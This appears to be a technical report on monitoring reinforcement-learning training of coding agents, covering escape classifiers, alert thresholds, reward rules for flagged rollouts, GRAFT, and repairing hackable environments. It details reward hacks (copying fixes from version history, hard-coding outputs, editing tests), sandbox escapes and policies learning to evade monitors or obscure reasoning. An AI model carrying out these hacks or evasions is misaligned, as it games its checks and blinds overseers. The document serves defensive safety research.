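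Anthropic's classifier for stopping escapes holds the tool call before it runs, then ends the task. It also looks for aggressive probing of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. Anthropic modified the version for training environments so the policy would have no incentive to evade it. By the end of August, most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others an updated classifier. Anthropic has published no detection rate, false positive rate or delay for either version.

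If the classifier recognises the attempt, this design stops it before it does any damage. OpenAI's August design could not guarantee that. With this design, however, every false alarm immediately ends a legitimate rollout. Anthropic could lose fewer of these rollouts by refusing only the flagged call and letting the agent continue, but the agent could then look for another way out.

A blocking monitor for security exercises also needs a description of the attacks the task permits. Anthropic asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models to give their monitors the scope of the exercise, including the permitted targets and actions and the limits of the network. If an agent goes beyond that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. With the two companies that had nearly identical names, a list of permitted network addresses would have been a safer guide than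 the name alone.

Both companies still depend on containment for whatever their monitors miss. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) called for frontier training with no live internet access. It said the company relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training because it is less certain how a model will behave at that stage. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Nolan in September that "serious preventative controls" still seemed to be missing. Cutting off the internet is one such control. It also gives a non-blocking monitor more time, because an agent that escapes its sandbox must get through another barrier before it can harm anyone outside.

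### The reward hacks these systems leave alone

Both live systems mainly check for agents that cross a security boundary. But an agent can carry out the ordinary reward hacks of coding tasks inside its sandbox, using only the files it was given. It can find the maintainers' fix in the version history and paste it in, hard-code the expected outputs, or write empty code that happens to pass weak tests. Escape classifiers and network logs aren't designed to catch these hacks.

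OpenAI's system covers some of this. NDTV Profit says the language-model reviewer also looks for deception and attempts to manipulate evaluations. But after a flag, OpenAI's security investigators look for incidents that may need someone to intervene, while its alignment investigators separately study behaviour that may deserve research but poses no immediate risk. A hard-coded answer would normally go to the alignment investigators, who have no reason to stop the rollout. OpenAI tracks such flags throughout training and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run.

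Anthropic has a separate monitor that searches its training data for reward hacks, according to Diario TI. This kind of check, like the ROME team's and IQuest-Q1's audits, can find a hack without interrupting it. So there is public evidence of live systems that stop escapes and of rules that block particular shortcuts, but very little evidence of systems that recognise an ordinary hack from its context and end the rollout.

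### Choosing a response

A controller can do more than stop a rollout or let it run.

| Response | What happens | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The agent continues and the alert goes to a later audit | Almost nothing |
| Escalate | The agent continues while a stronger monitor or a person looks | One more check |
| Block one action | The agent receives a refusal and continues | One command, or the whole attempt if the honest solution needs that command |
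| Pause with a snapshot | The rollout freezes and can resume from its saved state | A delay, and the resources it holds during the review |
| End the rollout | The attempt stops for good | One honest attempt |
| Halt every rollout of the task | All current attempts stop and no new ones start | Every honest attempt in progress, and use of the task until someone clears it |

Pausing has limits as a compromise. The snapshot must include the files, the running programs and the model's conversation, but it can't include anything outside the sandbox. If the agent has opened a tunnel to another machine, that machine keeps running while the sandbox is frozen, so the controller has to cut the connection as well.

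A paused rollout also goes out of date. In the asynchronous training that *LEGO-RL* measured, the policy changed about once an hour. A rollout that waits ten hours for a reviewer to come to work would be about ten policy versions behind when it resumed. A trainer that discards rollouts beyond a certain age, as the ROME team's does, might discard it even if the reviewer found no cheating in it.

Halting the whole task makes sense when several attempts show the same problem, because a leaked answer is available to all of them. If a monitor flags 5% of honest rollouts and its errors are independent, it will flag three or more attempts in only 0.6% of groups of eight honest attempts. That would still cause about 72 false halts among the 12,500 groups in a run of 100,000 rollouts. The number would probably be higher in practice, because similar attempts at the same task tend to set off the same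 false alarm.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Let *p* be the probability that a rollout is a hack, given everything the monitor has seen. The developer should stop the rollout when

p × C_hack > (1 − p) × C_honest

where *C_hack* is the cost of letting a hack run to completion and *C_honest* is the cost of losing an honest rollout. Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

p > C_honest / (C_honest + C_hack)

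We can measure the C values in rollouts, where 1 is the computation for one complete attempt. Suppose the alert comes when an attempt is 90% complete. If the agent was honest, replacing the attempt means repeating the work already done, so C_honest is 0.9.

If the agent is hard-coding an answer, letting it finish wastes the remaining 0.1 of a rollout. The final audit may also miss the hack, and training would then reinforce it. If the audit misses 18% of hacks and each missed hack does damage equal to ten rollouts, the expected damage is 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 rollouts, so C_hack is 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9. If the agent is leaving the sandbox, it may also harm someone outside, which no later audit can undo. We count this harm as 1,000 rollouts.

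| | Hard-coded answer | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of losing an honest rollout | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cost of a completed hack | 1.9 | About 1,002 |
| Stop when *p* exceeds | 32% | 0.09% |

The damage figures of 10 and 1,000 are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. But the gap between the thresholds is so large that, even if the figures are far off, a developer should not set one threshold for every kind of alert. If the harm from an escape were only 100 rollouts, the threshold would still be below 1%.

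The threshold also depends on when the alert arrives. When a rollout is only 10% complete, the threshold for the hard-coded answer falls to 3.6%, because the developer has little to lose by stopping and more computation to save. But the evidence is usually weaker at that stage, and the rule compares stopping now only with never stopping, not with waiting for more evidence. If a hack does no harm until submission, the developer loses little by waiting a few more turns, which may show whether the alert is correct. Waiting is much more dangerous when the next action could connect to an outside system.

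To use the rule, the developer needs the actual probability that a rollout is a hack, which may differ from a language model's suspiciousness rating. To find the probability for a rating of 0.8, the developer has to take past rollouts with that rating and count what fraction were hacks. The rule also doesn't account for what the policy learns from having its rollouts stopped, which can change how often it hacks and how well it hides the hacks.

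### How often an alert is right

Take a run of 100,000 rollouts in which 2% are hacks, and a monitor that catches 82% of hacks and flags 5% of honest rollouts, as the one that Bercovich and colleagues tested did with full reasoning. At those rates:

- 2,000 × 0.82 = 1,640 true alerts
- 98,000 × 0.05 = 4,900 false alerts
- 1,640 / (1,640 + 4,900) = 25%

So one alert in four is correct. In the example above, that is too low to justify stopping a nearly finished rollout for a hard-coded answer, so the developer should let the rollout finish and then audit it.

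A second monitor can improve this by reading only the 6,540 flagged rollouts. If it confirms 90% of the true alerts, how much it helps depends on how many false alerts it rejects.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 1,640 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Second monitor confirms 5% of false alerts | 1,476 | 245 | 86% |
| Second monitor confirms 40% of false alerts | 1,476 | 1,960 | 43% |

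The 5% figure is realistic only if the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both are language models reading the same text, whatever misled one may well mislead the other, and the result could be closer to the last row. OpenAI's layers partly avoid this because they use different evidence, from the model's activations at the start to network logs at the end.

At ten minutes per alert, reviewing 6,540 alerts takes 1,090 hours, and reviewing 1,721 takes 287. A reviewer who has to dismiss three false alarms for every real one may also start dismissing the real ones.

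The second monitor checks only the rollouts that the first one flagged, so it cannot catch hacks the first one missed. It also rejects 164 true alerts, which lowers the share of hacks caught from 82% to 74%. OpenAI passes on a random 5% of the activity its classifiers did not flag, and a sample like this helps to measure how many hacks the first monitor misses. In the example, the first monitor leaves 93,460 rollouts unflagged, and 360 of them are hacks. A 5% sample would contain about 4,670 rollouts and 18 hacks. If the second monitor recognised all 18, the developer could multiply by 20 and estimate 360 missed hacks, with a standard error of about 85.

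Escapes are much rarer than ordinary hacks, so a far larger share of the alerts for them are false. If 10 of the 100,000 rollouts tried to leave the sandbox, a monitor with the same error rates would raise about 8 true alerts and 5,000 false ones, so only 0.16% of its alerts would be right. That is still above the 0.09% threshold, so ending all 5,008 rollouts would be better than letting them all run. It would be less wasteful to block only the flagged action, or pause for a second check, and end the rollout only if the suspicion was confirmed.

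### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates a 20% overhead for its August system, though the overhead varies widely between workloads. A spokesperson described it as an internal research cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The estimate covers only inference, the computation that models use to generate their output. If rollouts make up 70% of the cost of training, as in the estimate *Let It Flow* cites, and nearly all of that is inference, the monitoring would add about 14% to the total.

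Most of the saving in a layered system comes from how little the costly monitor has to read. If the cheap detector costs *c₁* per rollout, the costly one *c₂*, and a share *q* of rollouts reaches the costly one, the average cost is

c₁ + q × c₂

Suppose a detector adds 1% to the compute for each rollout it checks, and a monitor adds 40%. If the detector checks every rollout and the monitor reads only the 6.5% it flags, together they add 3.6% overall, compared with 40% for running the monitor on everything. Having the monitor also read a random 5% of the rest raises the total to 5.5%. OpenAI loses this saving when its most advanced training runs skip the activation classifiers, so the August estimate may not apply to those runs.

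Stopping hacks early also saves computation, but far less than the monitoring uses. With the better second monitor, stopping rollouts at their halfway point would save half the computation for 1,476 hacked rollouts and waste half the computation for 245 honest ones. The net saving is equivalent to about 615 rollouts out of 100,000, or 0.6%, while the monitoring adds 20%. At these detection rates, the monitoring would save more computation than it uses only if more than half of all rollouts were hacks.

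## What stopping or penalising a rollout does to training

Stopping hacks saves little computation. The main benefit to training is that it can keep the policy from learning to hack, and whether it does depends on how the trainer scores a stopped rollout. An attempt that ends at turn 12 has produced no patch to test, so the developer needs a rule for grading it.

### Four rules for scoring a hack

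In the date library group, two honest repairs pass, one rollout hacks the task by pasting in the maintainers' fix, and five honest attempts fail. The trainer can leave the hack's reward at 1, change it to 0, drop the rollout from the group, or set its reward to −1. The table shows the advantages under each option.

| Rule for the hack | Hack | Each honest pass | Each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
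| Leave the reward at 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Score it 0 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Drop it | No update | +1.58 | −0.63 |
| Penalise it with −1 | −1.88 | +1.46 | −0.21 |

When the trainer drops the hack, the other seven rollouts have a mean reward of 2/7, or 0.286, and a standard deviation of 0.452, so each honest pass receives an advantage of (1 − 0.286) / 0.452 = +1.58. When the trainer instead gives the hack a reward of −1, the mean of all eight rewards is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.599, so the hack receives an advantage of (−1 − 0.125) / 0.599 = −1.88.

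Developers use several of these rules. IQuest-Q1's developers drop confirmed hacks, for example, while MiMo-V2.6's score them 0.

A score of 0 discourages a hack exactly as much as it discourages an honest failure. A penalty discourages the hack more, but it also makes honest failures look better by comparison, raising their advantage from −0.58 to −0.21. If the hack's reward were −10, the five failures would get an advantage of +0.29, so training would reinforce them. In this group, that happens whenever the hack's reward is below −2. The harsher penalty discourages the hack only a little more, because the formula can't give one rollout in eight an advantage below −2.65.

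A negative advantage also discourages any useful work in the same trajectory, such as the eleven turns the cheating agent may have spent reading the bug report and the code.

### Whether cheating still pays

A monitor misses some hacks, so a developer also needs to know what cheating earns on average. Suppose it catches a share *c* of hacks and wrongly flags a share *f* of honest rollouts, an honest attempt passes with probability *s*, and every hack that escapes the monitor earns the full reward. If flagged rollouts score 0, the average rewards are

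cheating: 1 − c

honest work: s × (1 − f)

Bercovich and colleagues measured a *c* of 82% and an *f* of 5% with full reasoning. At those rates, cheating earns an average reward of 0.18, and honest work earns more only if it passes at least 19% of the time. Many developers train on much harder tasks. At a pass rate of 2%, honest work earns 0.019, so cheating earns about nine times as much reward even though the monitor catches most of it.

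With a reward of −1 for flagged rollouts, cheating has an expected reward of 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64. Honest work at a 2% pass rate now has the higher expected reward, at 0.019 − 0.05 = −0.03. Dropping flagged rollouts can't reverse the incentive like this. It only slows the spread of cheating, because it removes caught hacks from the update while those the monitor misses still earn a positive advantage.

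### The honest attempts that a monitor removes

False alarms do the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose only one of eight honest agents repairs the library, which should give it an advantage of +2.65. If the monitor flags that repair by mistake and the trainer scores it 0 or drops it, the remaining rewards are all equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the trainer scores it −1, the correct repair gets an advantage of −2.65 and the seven failures get +0.38, so training discourages the repair and reinforces the failures. On an easier task that six of eight agents pass, dropping one pass only raises the advantage of the other five from +0.58 to +0.63.

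A monitor that checks every step also interrupts a larger share of long rollouts than of short ones. At the earlier error rate of 0.1% per step, it interrupts 5% of honest 50-step rollouts and 26% of honest 300-step ones. If the trainer drops these rollouts, the policy learns from fewer examples of long repairs. If the trainer scores them 0, the average reward for a repair that always works is 0.95 at 50 steps but 0.74 at 300, so the policy learns to prefer short rollouts. A developer can check for this skew by measuring false alarms separately for short and long rollouts.

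### Pressure to avoid the monitor

Suppose a group of eight rollouts has two honest passes, four honest failures, and two hacks, only one of which the monitor catches. The scoring rule may then reward whatever made the other hack harder to notice, even if the policy has no information about the monitor.

| Rule for the caught hack | Caught hack | Missed hack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the reward at 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
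| Drop it | No update | +1.15 | 1.15 |
| Score it 0 | −0.77 | +1.29 | 2.07 |
| Penalise it with −1 | −1.89 | +1.13 | 3.02 |

The difference measures how strongly the update favours hacks that escape the monitor over hacks it catches. It is largest for the penalty, which also does the most to reward honest work. Dropping rollouts has a smaller effect, but it still favours undetected hacks because it removes only the hacks that the monitor can recognise.

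### Penalties and dropping in practice

Wong and colleagues tested these choices on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, in three environments where it learned to cheat without being prompted to.

| Environment | Reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles | Replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer; 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Endorse the patient's mistaken suggestion |
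| Short biographies | Scores for detail, correctness and quality, with detail counted twice | Invent facts |

The work began in December 2025 with the coding environment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), a workshop version by the same researchers, compared three kinds of countermeasure in coding and medical chat. The full study added the biographies and ran each setting ten times, with 200 training steps for the biographies and 400 for the others. Each step used 16 prompts, with 16 answers per prompt. A coding run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

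The researchers compared two realistic monitors: an activation classifier trained on data from outside each environment, and a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B. They also built artificial monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random.

In the coding environment, most runs still ended in hacking when either realistic monitor imposed a penalty. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy matched or beat realistic monitors that were at least as accurate before training. The researchers attribute this to the artificial monitors making random mistakes, which the policy can't learn to exploit, while a real monitor repeatedly misses the same kinds of hack.

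The size of the penalty may be part of the explanation. By default it equalled the 3.0 reward for passing, so a caught hack kept only the 0.5 for code that compiles, the same as an ordinary wrong answer. Wong and colleagues calculate that if the monitor is 90% accurate and 35% of honest attempts are correct, a hack earns 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Before training, their judge caught 67% of hacks and flagged 3.5% of honest answers. At those rates a hack earns 1.48 and an honest attempt 1.45, so hacking already earned slightly more on average before the policy had learned anything about the judge.

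Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also increased the incentive to evade the monitor. The researchers measured evasion of the classifier by comparing its scores on the trained model's activations with its scores on the original model's. Across the settings they tried, the monitor's share of the reward correlated negatively with hacking (−0.65) and, more weakly, with classifier scores (−0.24). When the penalty was twice the reward for passing and rose with the classifier's score, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that the monitor didn't flag.

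In one run, the policy never learned to hack, but the classifier monitoring it became much less reliable. The classifier had raised many false alarms, and the policy had learned to avoid them. On a fixed set of recorded hacks, the classifier's detection rate fell from 89% to 48%. The run would have looked like a complete success to a developer who checked only the answers.

Dropping flagged answers prevented this change in the classifier's scores, but hacking still spread through examples that the classifier had missed from the start. Dropping answers flagged by the language-model judge did not help.

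Dropping every true hack, using perfect labels, didn't always prevent hacking. It kept the hacking rate at 0.9% in the first experiments, which had three runs of 200 steps, but hacking broke out in four of ten runs in the larger study. The labels covered only successful hacks without a correct solution. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned the full reward, so replacing the tests became more common. A trainer therefore needs to drop attempted hacks as well.

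Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the model could initially solve 49% of the training problems, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with all unmonitored runs when it could solve 20%. This fits the comparison of average rewards, since honest work gets a higher average reward when it succeeds more often. A more capable judge also helped. GLM 5.1 was no more accurate as a judge than Qwen3 235B before training, but the model trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the model trained with Qwen3 235B.

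The researchers then applied these lessons to the other two environments, using easier training problems and setting the monitors to flag more answers. They dropped the answers the classifier flagged and used a more capable judge for the penalties. The figures below show the fall in the hacking rate compared with unmonitored training.

| Environment | Activation classifier with dropping | Language-model judge with penalty |
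|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | 22.4 points | 23.2 points |
| Biographies | 9 points | 86.2 points |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole, and performance fell by only 1.2 points with the classifier. But on a separate test set, the classifier flagged 48% of honest answers along with 75% of hacks. Losing about half the honest answers may be acceptable when each takes a few seconds to produce, but it would waste a lot of compute for an agent whose rollouts last an hour.

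The study also differs from agent training because each attempt was a single answer of at most 1,536 tokens, without written reasoning, and the researchers knew every loophole in advance. It is good evidence that a monitor's accuracy before training doesn't predict how well it will work during training, but it doesn't show which penalty a developer should use for a frontier agent.

### Confining what the policy learns from hacks

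A trainer can also keep the reward for a hack but restrict which parts of the model learn from it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this called GRAFT, which freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to each layer, a "retain" set for wanted behaviour and a "forget" set for unwanted behaviour.

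1. The model attempts the tasks with both sets switched on.
2. If the monitor doesn't flag a rollout, the trainer updates both sets.
3. If the monitor flags it, the trainer updates only the forget set, at double strength.
4. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

The double strength keeps the total learning from flagged and unflagged rollouts about equal. Without it, the model would learn more slowly from caught hacks, and using the monitor would again favour the hacks it missed.

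GRAFT computes the mean reward from the unflagged rollouts and the standard deviation from all of them. In the original date library group, the hack and the two honest passes would each receive (1 − 0.286) / 0.484 = +1.48, but the hack's update would reach only the forget set. If the monitor caught one hack and missed another, both would receive +1.14, so the reward would not favour the missed one.

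The main test used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle. The model returned both its solution and the test that checked it, so it could cheat by changing either. The monitor recognised only one of the three known kinds of hack.

| Model | Attempts that hacked |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained with a penalty | About 26% |
| Trained with both sets of neurons but no routing, forget set deleted | About 22% |
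| GRAFT, before deleting the forget set | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, after deleting the forget set | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the kind of hack that the monitor recognised, but the model learned another kind. The model would have looked honest to a developer who relied on that monitor. GRAFT's final model had a solve rate about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, and it solved about as many as the best alternatives.

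Deleting the forget set also removes hacks that the monitor never flagged, and the reason isn't obvious. In the puzzle, it may be partly because those hacks never became common. The model was already earning the reward through hacks the monitor recognised, so it had little to gain from finding others. Ward and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms, in which the forget set takes up much of what an undetected hack would otherwise teach the rest of the model, but they describe their evidence as limited.

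In six very simple environments with a 135-million-parameter model, the hacks that remained after penalising or dropping flagged rollouts were almost all undetectable. GRAFT left fewer hacks than any other method, though for a minority of its rollouts the researchers switched off the forget set and penalised the flagged answers. When they swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in one environment, the GRAFT model hacked about 60% of the time, so the method can fail when what the model learns from caught hacks doesn't carry over to the others.

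In a third test, the researchers trained Qwen3-32B on agents' recorded attempts from Terminal Wrench instead of using reinforcement learning. Half of the attempts were hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labelled. On 99 new tasks, with a prompt that asked it to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, most methods had hack rates below about 5%, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers trained one model per method, so chance could account for some of the differences.

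The published tests don't cover reinforcement learning of agents over many turns, or monitors that are themselves language models. In live training, the policy that performs GRAFT's rollouts still contains the forget set, so it keeps hacking until training ends. That may be tolerable when the hack is a pasted fix, but not when the agent breaks out of its sandbox. If the policy starts hacking on every attempt, it produces no honest passes to learn from. A rollout that a controller stops halfway still has no reward, so the developer would have to let most hacks finish.

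### Should a monitor's verdict affect the reward?

Some researchers argue that developers should keep monitors out of the reward, because a policy trained against a monitor may learn to hide its hacks from the developer. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025), which Wong and colleagues cite, found that penalties based on a model's chain of thought could fail to stop reward hacking and lead the model to obscure its reasoning. Wong and colleagues' own results suggest that training against one monitor can also make others less accurate. In three coding runs, the accuracy of the judge that imposed the penalties fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges, which the policy had never trained against, fell by 30% to 34%.

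The case for using the verdict is that training reinforces hacks that are left alone. All unmonitored runs on the hard coding problems ended in hacking, and dropping hacks from training failed in four of ten runs even with perfect labels. A penalty also does not always teach concealment. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) finds that training against a detector can produce either honesty or obfuscation.

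Ward and colleagues provide some of the clearest evidence against penalties, but they deliberately chose environments and monitors for which penalties fail. They did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. Penalties also often produced better performance on the intended task than GRAFT did, so Ward and colleagues recommend weighing the risk of concealment against the benefit of more effective learning.

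Whether to penalise a rollout should therefore depend on what the monitor reads. A penalty is relatively safe if it is based on a log showing that the agent opened a planted answer file, because the policy can avoid it only by not opening the file or by finding another route to the answer. If the monitor instead judges the agent's reasoning or explanations, the policy can avoid the penalty by changing what it writes while continuing to cheat, so there is a stronger case for keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward.

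A developer who uses a monitor's verdicts in training needs another way to measure hacking, because a drop in that monitor's alerts no longer shows that hacking has become rarer. Hidden tests, network logs and human audits of randomly chosen rollouts are better checks than a second judge, since the judges in the coding experiment became less accurate at the same time.

Anthropic says it modified its blocking classifier for training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it, but its statement does not explain the change. Anthropic may have chosen to end flagged rollouts and drop them from the update. That would create less pressure to evade the classifier than a penalty would, but it would still favour attempts that escape detection.

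Some countermeasures don't use a monitor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a training term that discourages the model from changing how it predicts the words of the prompt, while leaving it free to change its answers. This is meant to keep the model's understanding of the task close to the original. Across three tasks, it kept hacking below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. A developer could combine such a method with monitors that only measure hacking, so that training doesn't reward the model for evading them.

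### When the agent did nothing wrong

If a rollout stops because the task is unfair, a score of 0 punishes the agent for the developer's mistake. In the earlier group with four correct repairs, the one that timed out on an overloaded machine received an advantage of −0.77 instead of +1.00. If the trainer drops that rollout, the other three correct repairs receive +1.15 each, and the agent learns nothing from the timed-out one. Running it again on a working machine would restore the correct advantages, but some or all of the rollout would have to be repeated.

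If a defect affects every attempt at a task, the developer should drop the whole group, including any passes. For example, when the tests require a function name that the task doesn't state, a lone pass may come from a lucky guess, a remembered detail or a cheat, and training would strongly reinforce whatever produced it. If the developer is certain the task was impossible, another option is to reward the agent for saying so and stopping, as Anthropic does in tasks it builds for this purpose.

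Penalising a cheat on an unfair task also reinforces the honest attempts that failed. If seven agents fail honestly and one cheats, a reward of −1 for the cheat gives it an advantage of −2.65 and each honest failure +0.38. That seems reasonable if all seven agents fixed the bug, but agents that wrote bad code or gave up at once would receive the same +0.38. Dropping the group avoids reinforcing them.

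The policy can also exploit a rule that drops certain failed rollouts from training. If the trainer drops a rollout whenever the agent declares the task impossible or its sandbox crashes, failures that end this way aren't discouraged as other failures are, so they may become more common. In a group with two honest passes and six failures, for example, an ordinary failure receives an advantage of −0.58, while a dropped one receives no update. The trainer should therefore drop a rollout only on evidence that the agent can't easily produce, such as the server's own records or the same fault in other rollouts. If the share of dropped rollouts rises steadily, the environment may be getting worse, or the policy may have learned to trigger the rule.

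It can be hard to tell what caused a problem in a rollout, even with good records. For example, the early Opus 4.6 model accidentally cut off its own target. A score of 0 would discourage the mistake, but also the model's attempts to abort the task. When the cause is this unclear, dropping the rollout is safer.

### Ending hopeless rollouts early

A developer may also want to stop honest attempts that seem certain to fail. This requires a monitor that predicts success, like the one in *E-valuator*, and a different scoring rule. If six of eight agents would fail and the trainer stops four of those six halfway through, it saves the equivalent of two full rollouts, or a quarter of the group's computation.

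A score of 0 is appropriate for these four because they would have earned 0 anyway. The passes still receive +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If the trainer drops the four instead, the passes receive only +1.00. If it stops and drops all six failures, only the two passes remain, and the policy gets no training signal from the group because their rewards are equal.

Stopping likely failures early can save enough computation to justify wrongly stopping a few rollouts that would have passed. On a task with a 2% pass rate, a group of 64 rollouts has a 73% chance of containing at least one pass. Suppose the trainer stops half of the failures at their midpoint but also wrongly stops 10% of the rollouts that would have passed. The chance of at least one pass falls to 69%, but the group uses about a quarter less computation, which is enough to run a third more rollouts.

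This calculation assumes that the mistakes are random. The predictor will probably stop rollouts that start slowly, such as those that spend many turns investigating a bug before changing any code. A score of 0 then teaches the policy to look promising early, even if the slower method works better. The developer can check for this by continuing a random 10% of the rollouts marked for stopping and counting how many pass. If many pass, the predictor is penalising a useful way of working.

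Early stopping can also favour hacks, because an agent that finds the published fix may seem likely to succeed long before an honest agent does. Suppose that in the original group of two honest passes, one hack and five failures, the predictor stops one of the honest repairs and lets the hack finish. The hack's advantage rises from +1.29 to +1.73, and the stopped repair receives −0.58. Developers who stop rollouts that look likely to fail therefore also need to check the ones they let continue for cheating.

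## Repairing an environment while training continues

The maintainers' fix stays in the version history, where other agents can find it, no matter how the trainer scores the agent that pasted it in. To close the loophole, the developer has to repair the environment, usually while other rollouts are still using it.

### One task from flag to repair

Suppose a monitor flags the rollout with the pasted fix. The developer first confirms that it is a hack by reading the trajectory, which shows that the agent opened the later fix and copied it. Checking only the code would not reveal the hack, because the code is correct.

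When an agent exploits weak tests, the code is better evidence. Rajan runs the suspicious patch and the reference solution on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and counts the patch as an exploit only if the results differ. A suspicious patch can turn out to be correct. Without showing Claude Sonnet 5.5 the reference solution, he asked it for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and 28 of the 91 that passed matched the reference solution.

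Next, the developer tries the hack in a fresh copy of the environment. If `git log --all` lists the later fix there, the flaw is in the stored image. If it doesn't, an earlier rollout may have left the fix behind, and the developer checks how the system resets its sandboxes.

Meanwhile, the developer quarantines the task so that no new rollouts start on it, but quarantine alone is a poor remedy. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, tried it on 256 coding tasks, permanently removing a task as soon as a detector flagged one of its rollouts. Only five tasks were left by step 55, and the model hacked more over the whole run than a model trained with no countermeasure. False alarms contribute to the loss of tasks because one false alarm is enough to remove a task. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest passes and its errors are independent, a group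 with 16 honest passes has a 56% chance of losing its task. A developer should therefore confirm a flag before keeping a task out of training for long, and needs a way to return repaired tasks to training.

The cause is often how the developer built the environment. In this case, the build script copied the whole repository, including changes made after the bug report. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) groups reward hacks by cause, such as leaked reference answers and solutions that agents can recover from the environment. *LEGO-RL* lists several flaws and the repair for each.

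| Flaw | Incidence before the repair | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the version history | 4.6–20.5% | Reduce the history to one commit while the agent works; restore it before grading |
| Agent downloads the published fix | 1.9% | Restrict outgoing connections with a firewall |
| Agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading; undo edits to their files |
| Grader applies the reference solution itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |
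| Repository does not build completely | Not given | Report a setup failure, not a reward of 0 |

The best repair is the smallest one that works, because every further change could break an honest solution. For the date library, the developer can delete just the commits made after the bug report, as *MiMo-V2.6* describes. Reducing the history to one commit would also remove the fix, but it would take away older commits that an honest agent might use. The MiMo developers clean caches in a similar way, removing anything that may contain the solution but keeping the outside packages that an offline build needs.

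### Testing the repair

The developer first checks that the reference solution passes in the repaired environment, and then that an attempt that changes nothing fails. *IQuest-Q1* requires both results. The MiMo developers run the tests eight times with and without the reference solution to find tests whose results vary.

The known hack must also stop working. If an agent hard-coded the expected weekdays, the developer can resubmit its code and check that it now fails. Resubmitting doesn't help with the pasted fix, because that code is correct and will still pass. The developer instead has to rerun the agent's commands and confirm that they no longer reveal the fix.

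An honest agent must still be able to solve the task after a repair. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a loop in which one model attacks an environment and another repairs it. A review rejects any repair that weakens a check without replacing it, hides the tests or changes what it means to complete the task. All known good solutions must then pass again. Finally, a model attempts the task from the original instructions, with no hints about the reference or the tests. If it succeeds, its solution joins the set that must pass after later repairs. According to Rajan, the method reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%.

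The last check is to have an agent look for new hacks. The MiMo developers gave their hacking agent examples from early experiments and asked it to find others. It found many that they had never seen during training and that their cleanup had missed. They repaired the environments and ran the agent again, repeating this until it could hack none of them. A policy that keeps improving during training may still find hacks that this agent could not.

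A careful review can still miss many hackable tasks. SWE-bench Pro's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks, about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark, once with only the agent's normal view and once with the tests visible, and it hacked 23 of them. The second attack was easier than a real one because a policy in training usually can't read the tests. But a policy may attempt a task hundreds of times, while Rajan's attacker had only two tries.

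### How a repair can make a task unfair

A stricter test may reject correct answers along with the hack. Suppose an agent hard-codes the weekdays that the date library's tests check, so the developer adds more dates. One is 29 February 1900, which never existed. The maintainers' code raises an error for this date, so the new test requires an error. A legitimate fix that returns an empty value now fails, although the bug report doesn't specify how to handle impossible dates. Running the maintainers' code and the old hack against the new tests would not reveal the mistake, because the maintainers' code passes and the hack fails, as intended.

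Automatically written tests often have a more obvious defect in that they reject correct solutions. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block known exploits in SWE-bench Verified, then ran them on the reference solutions, which are known to be correct. Of 111 tests, 40 passed, 65 failed and six gave no clear result. The check therefore caught 65 faulty tests, 61.9% of the 105 with a clear result. When he examined six failing tests from a run without this check, he found a bug in each, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the function's documentation.

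A language-model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. Rajan asked the judge whether each new test would block the exploit it targeted. To check the judge's approvals, he ran the approved tests on both the reference and the exploit. The table includes only approvals that he could check this way.

| Result for tests the judge approved | One run without the reference check | Three runs with it |
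|---|---|---|
| Test accepts the reference and blocks the exploit | 5 | 26 |
| Test rejects the reference | 14 | 0 |
| Test accepts both | 0 | 16 |

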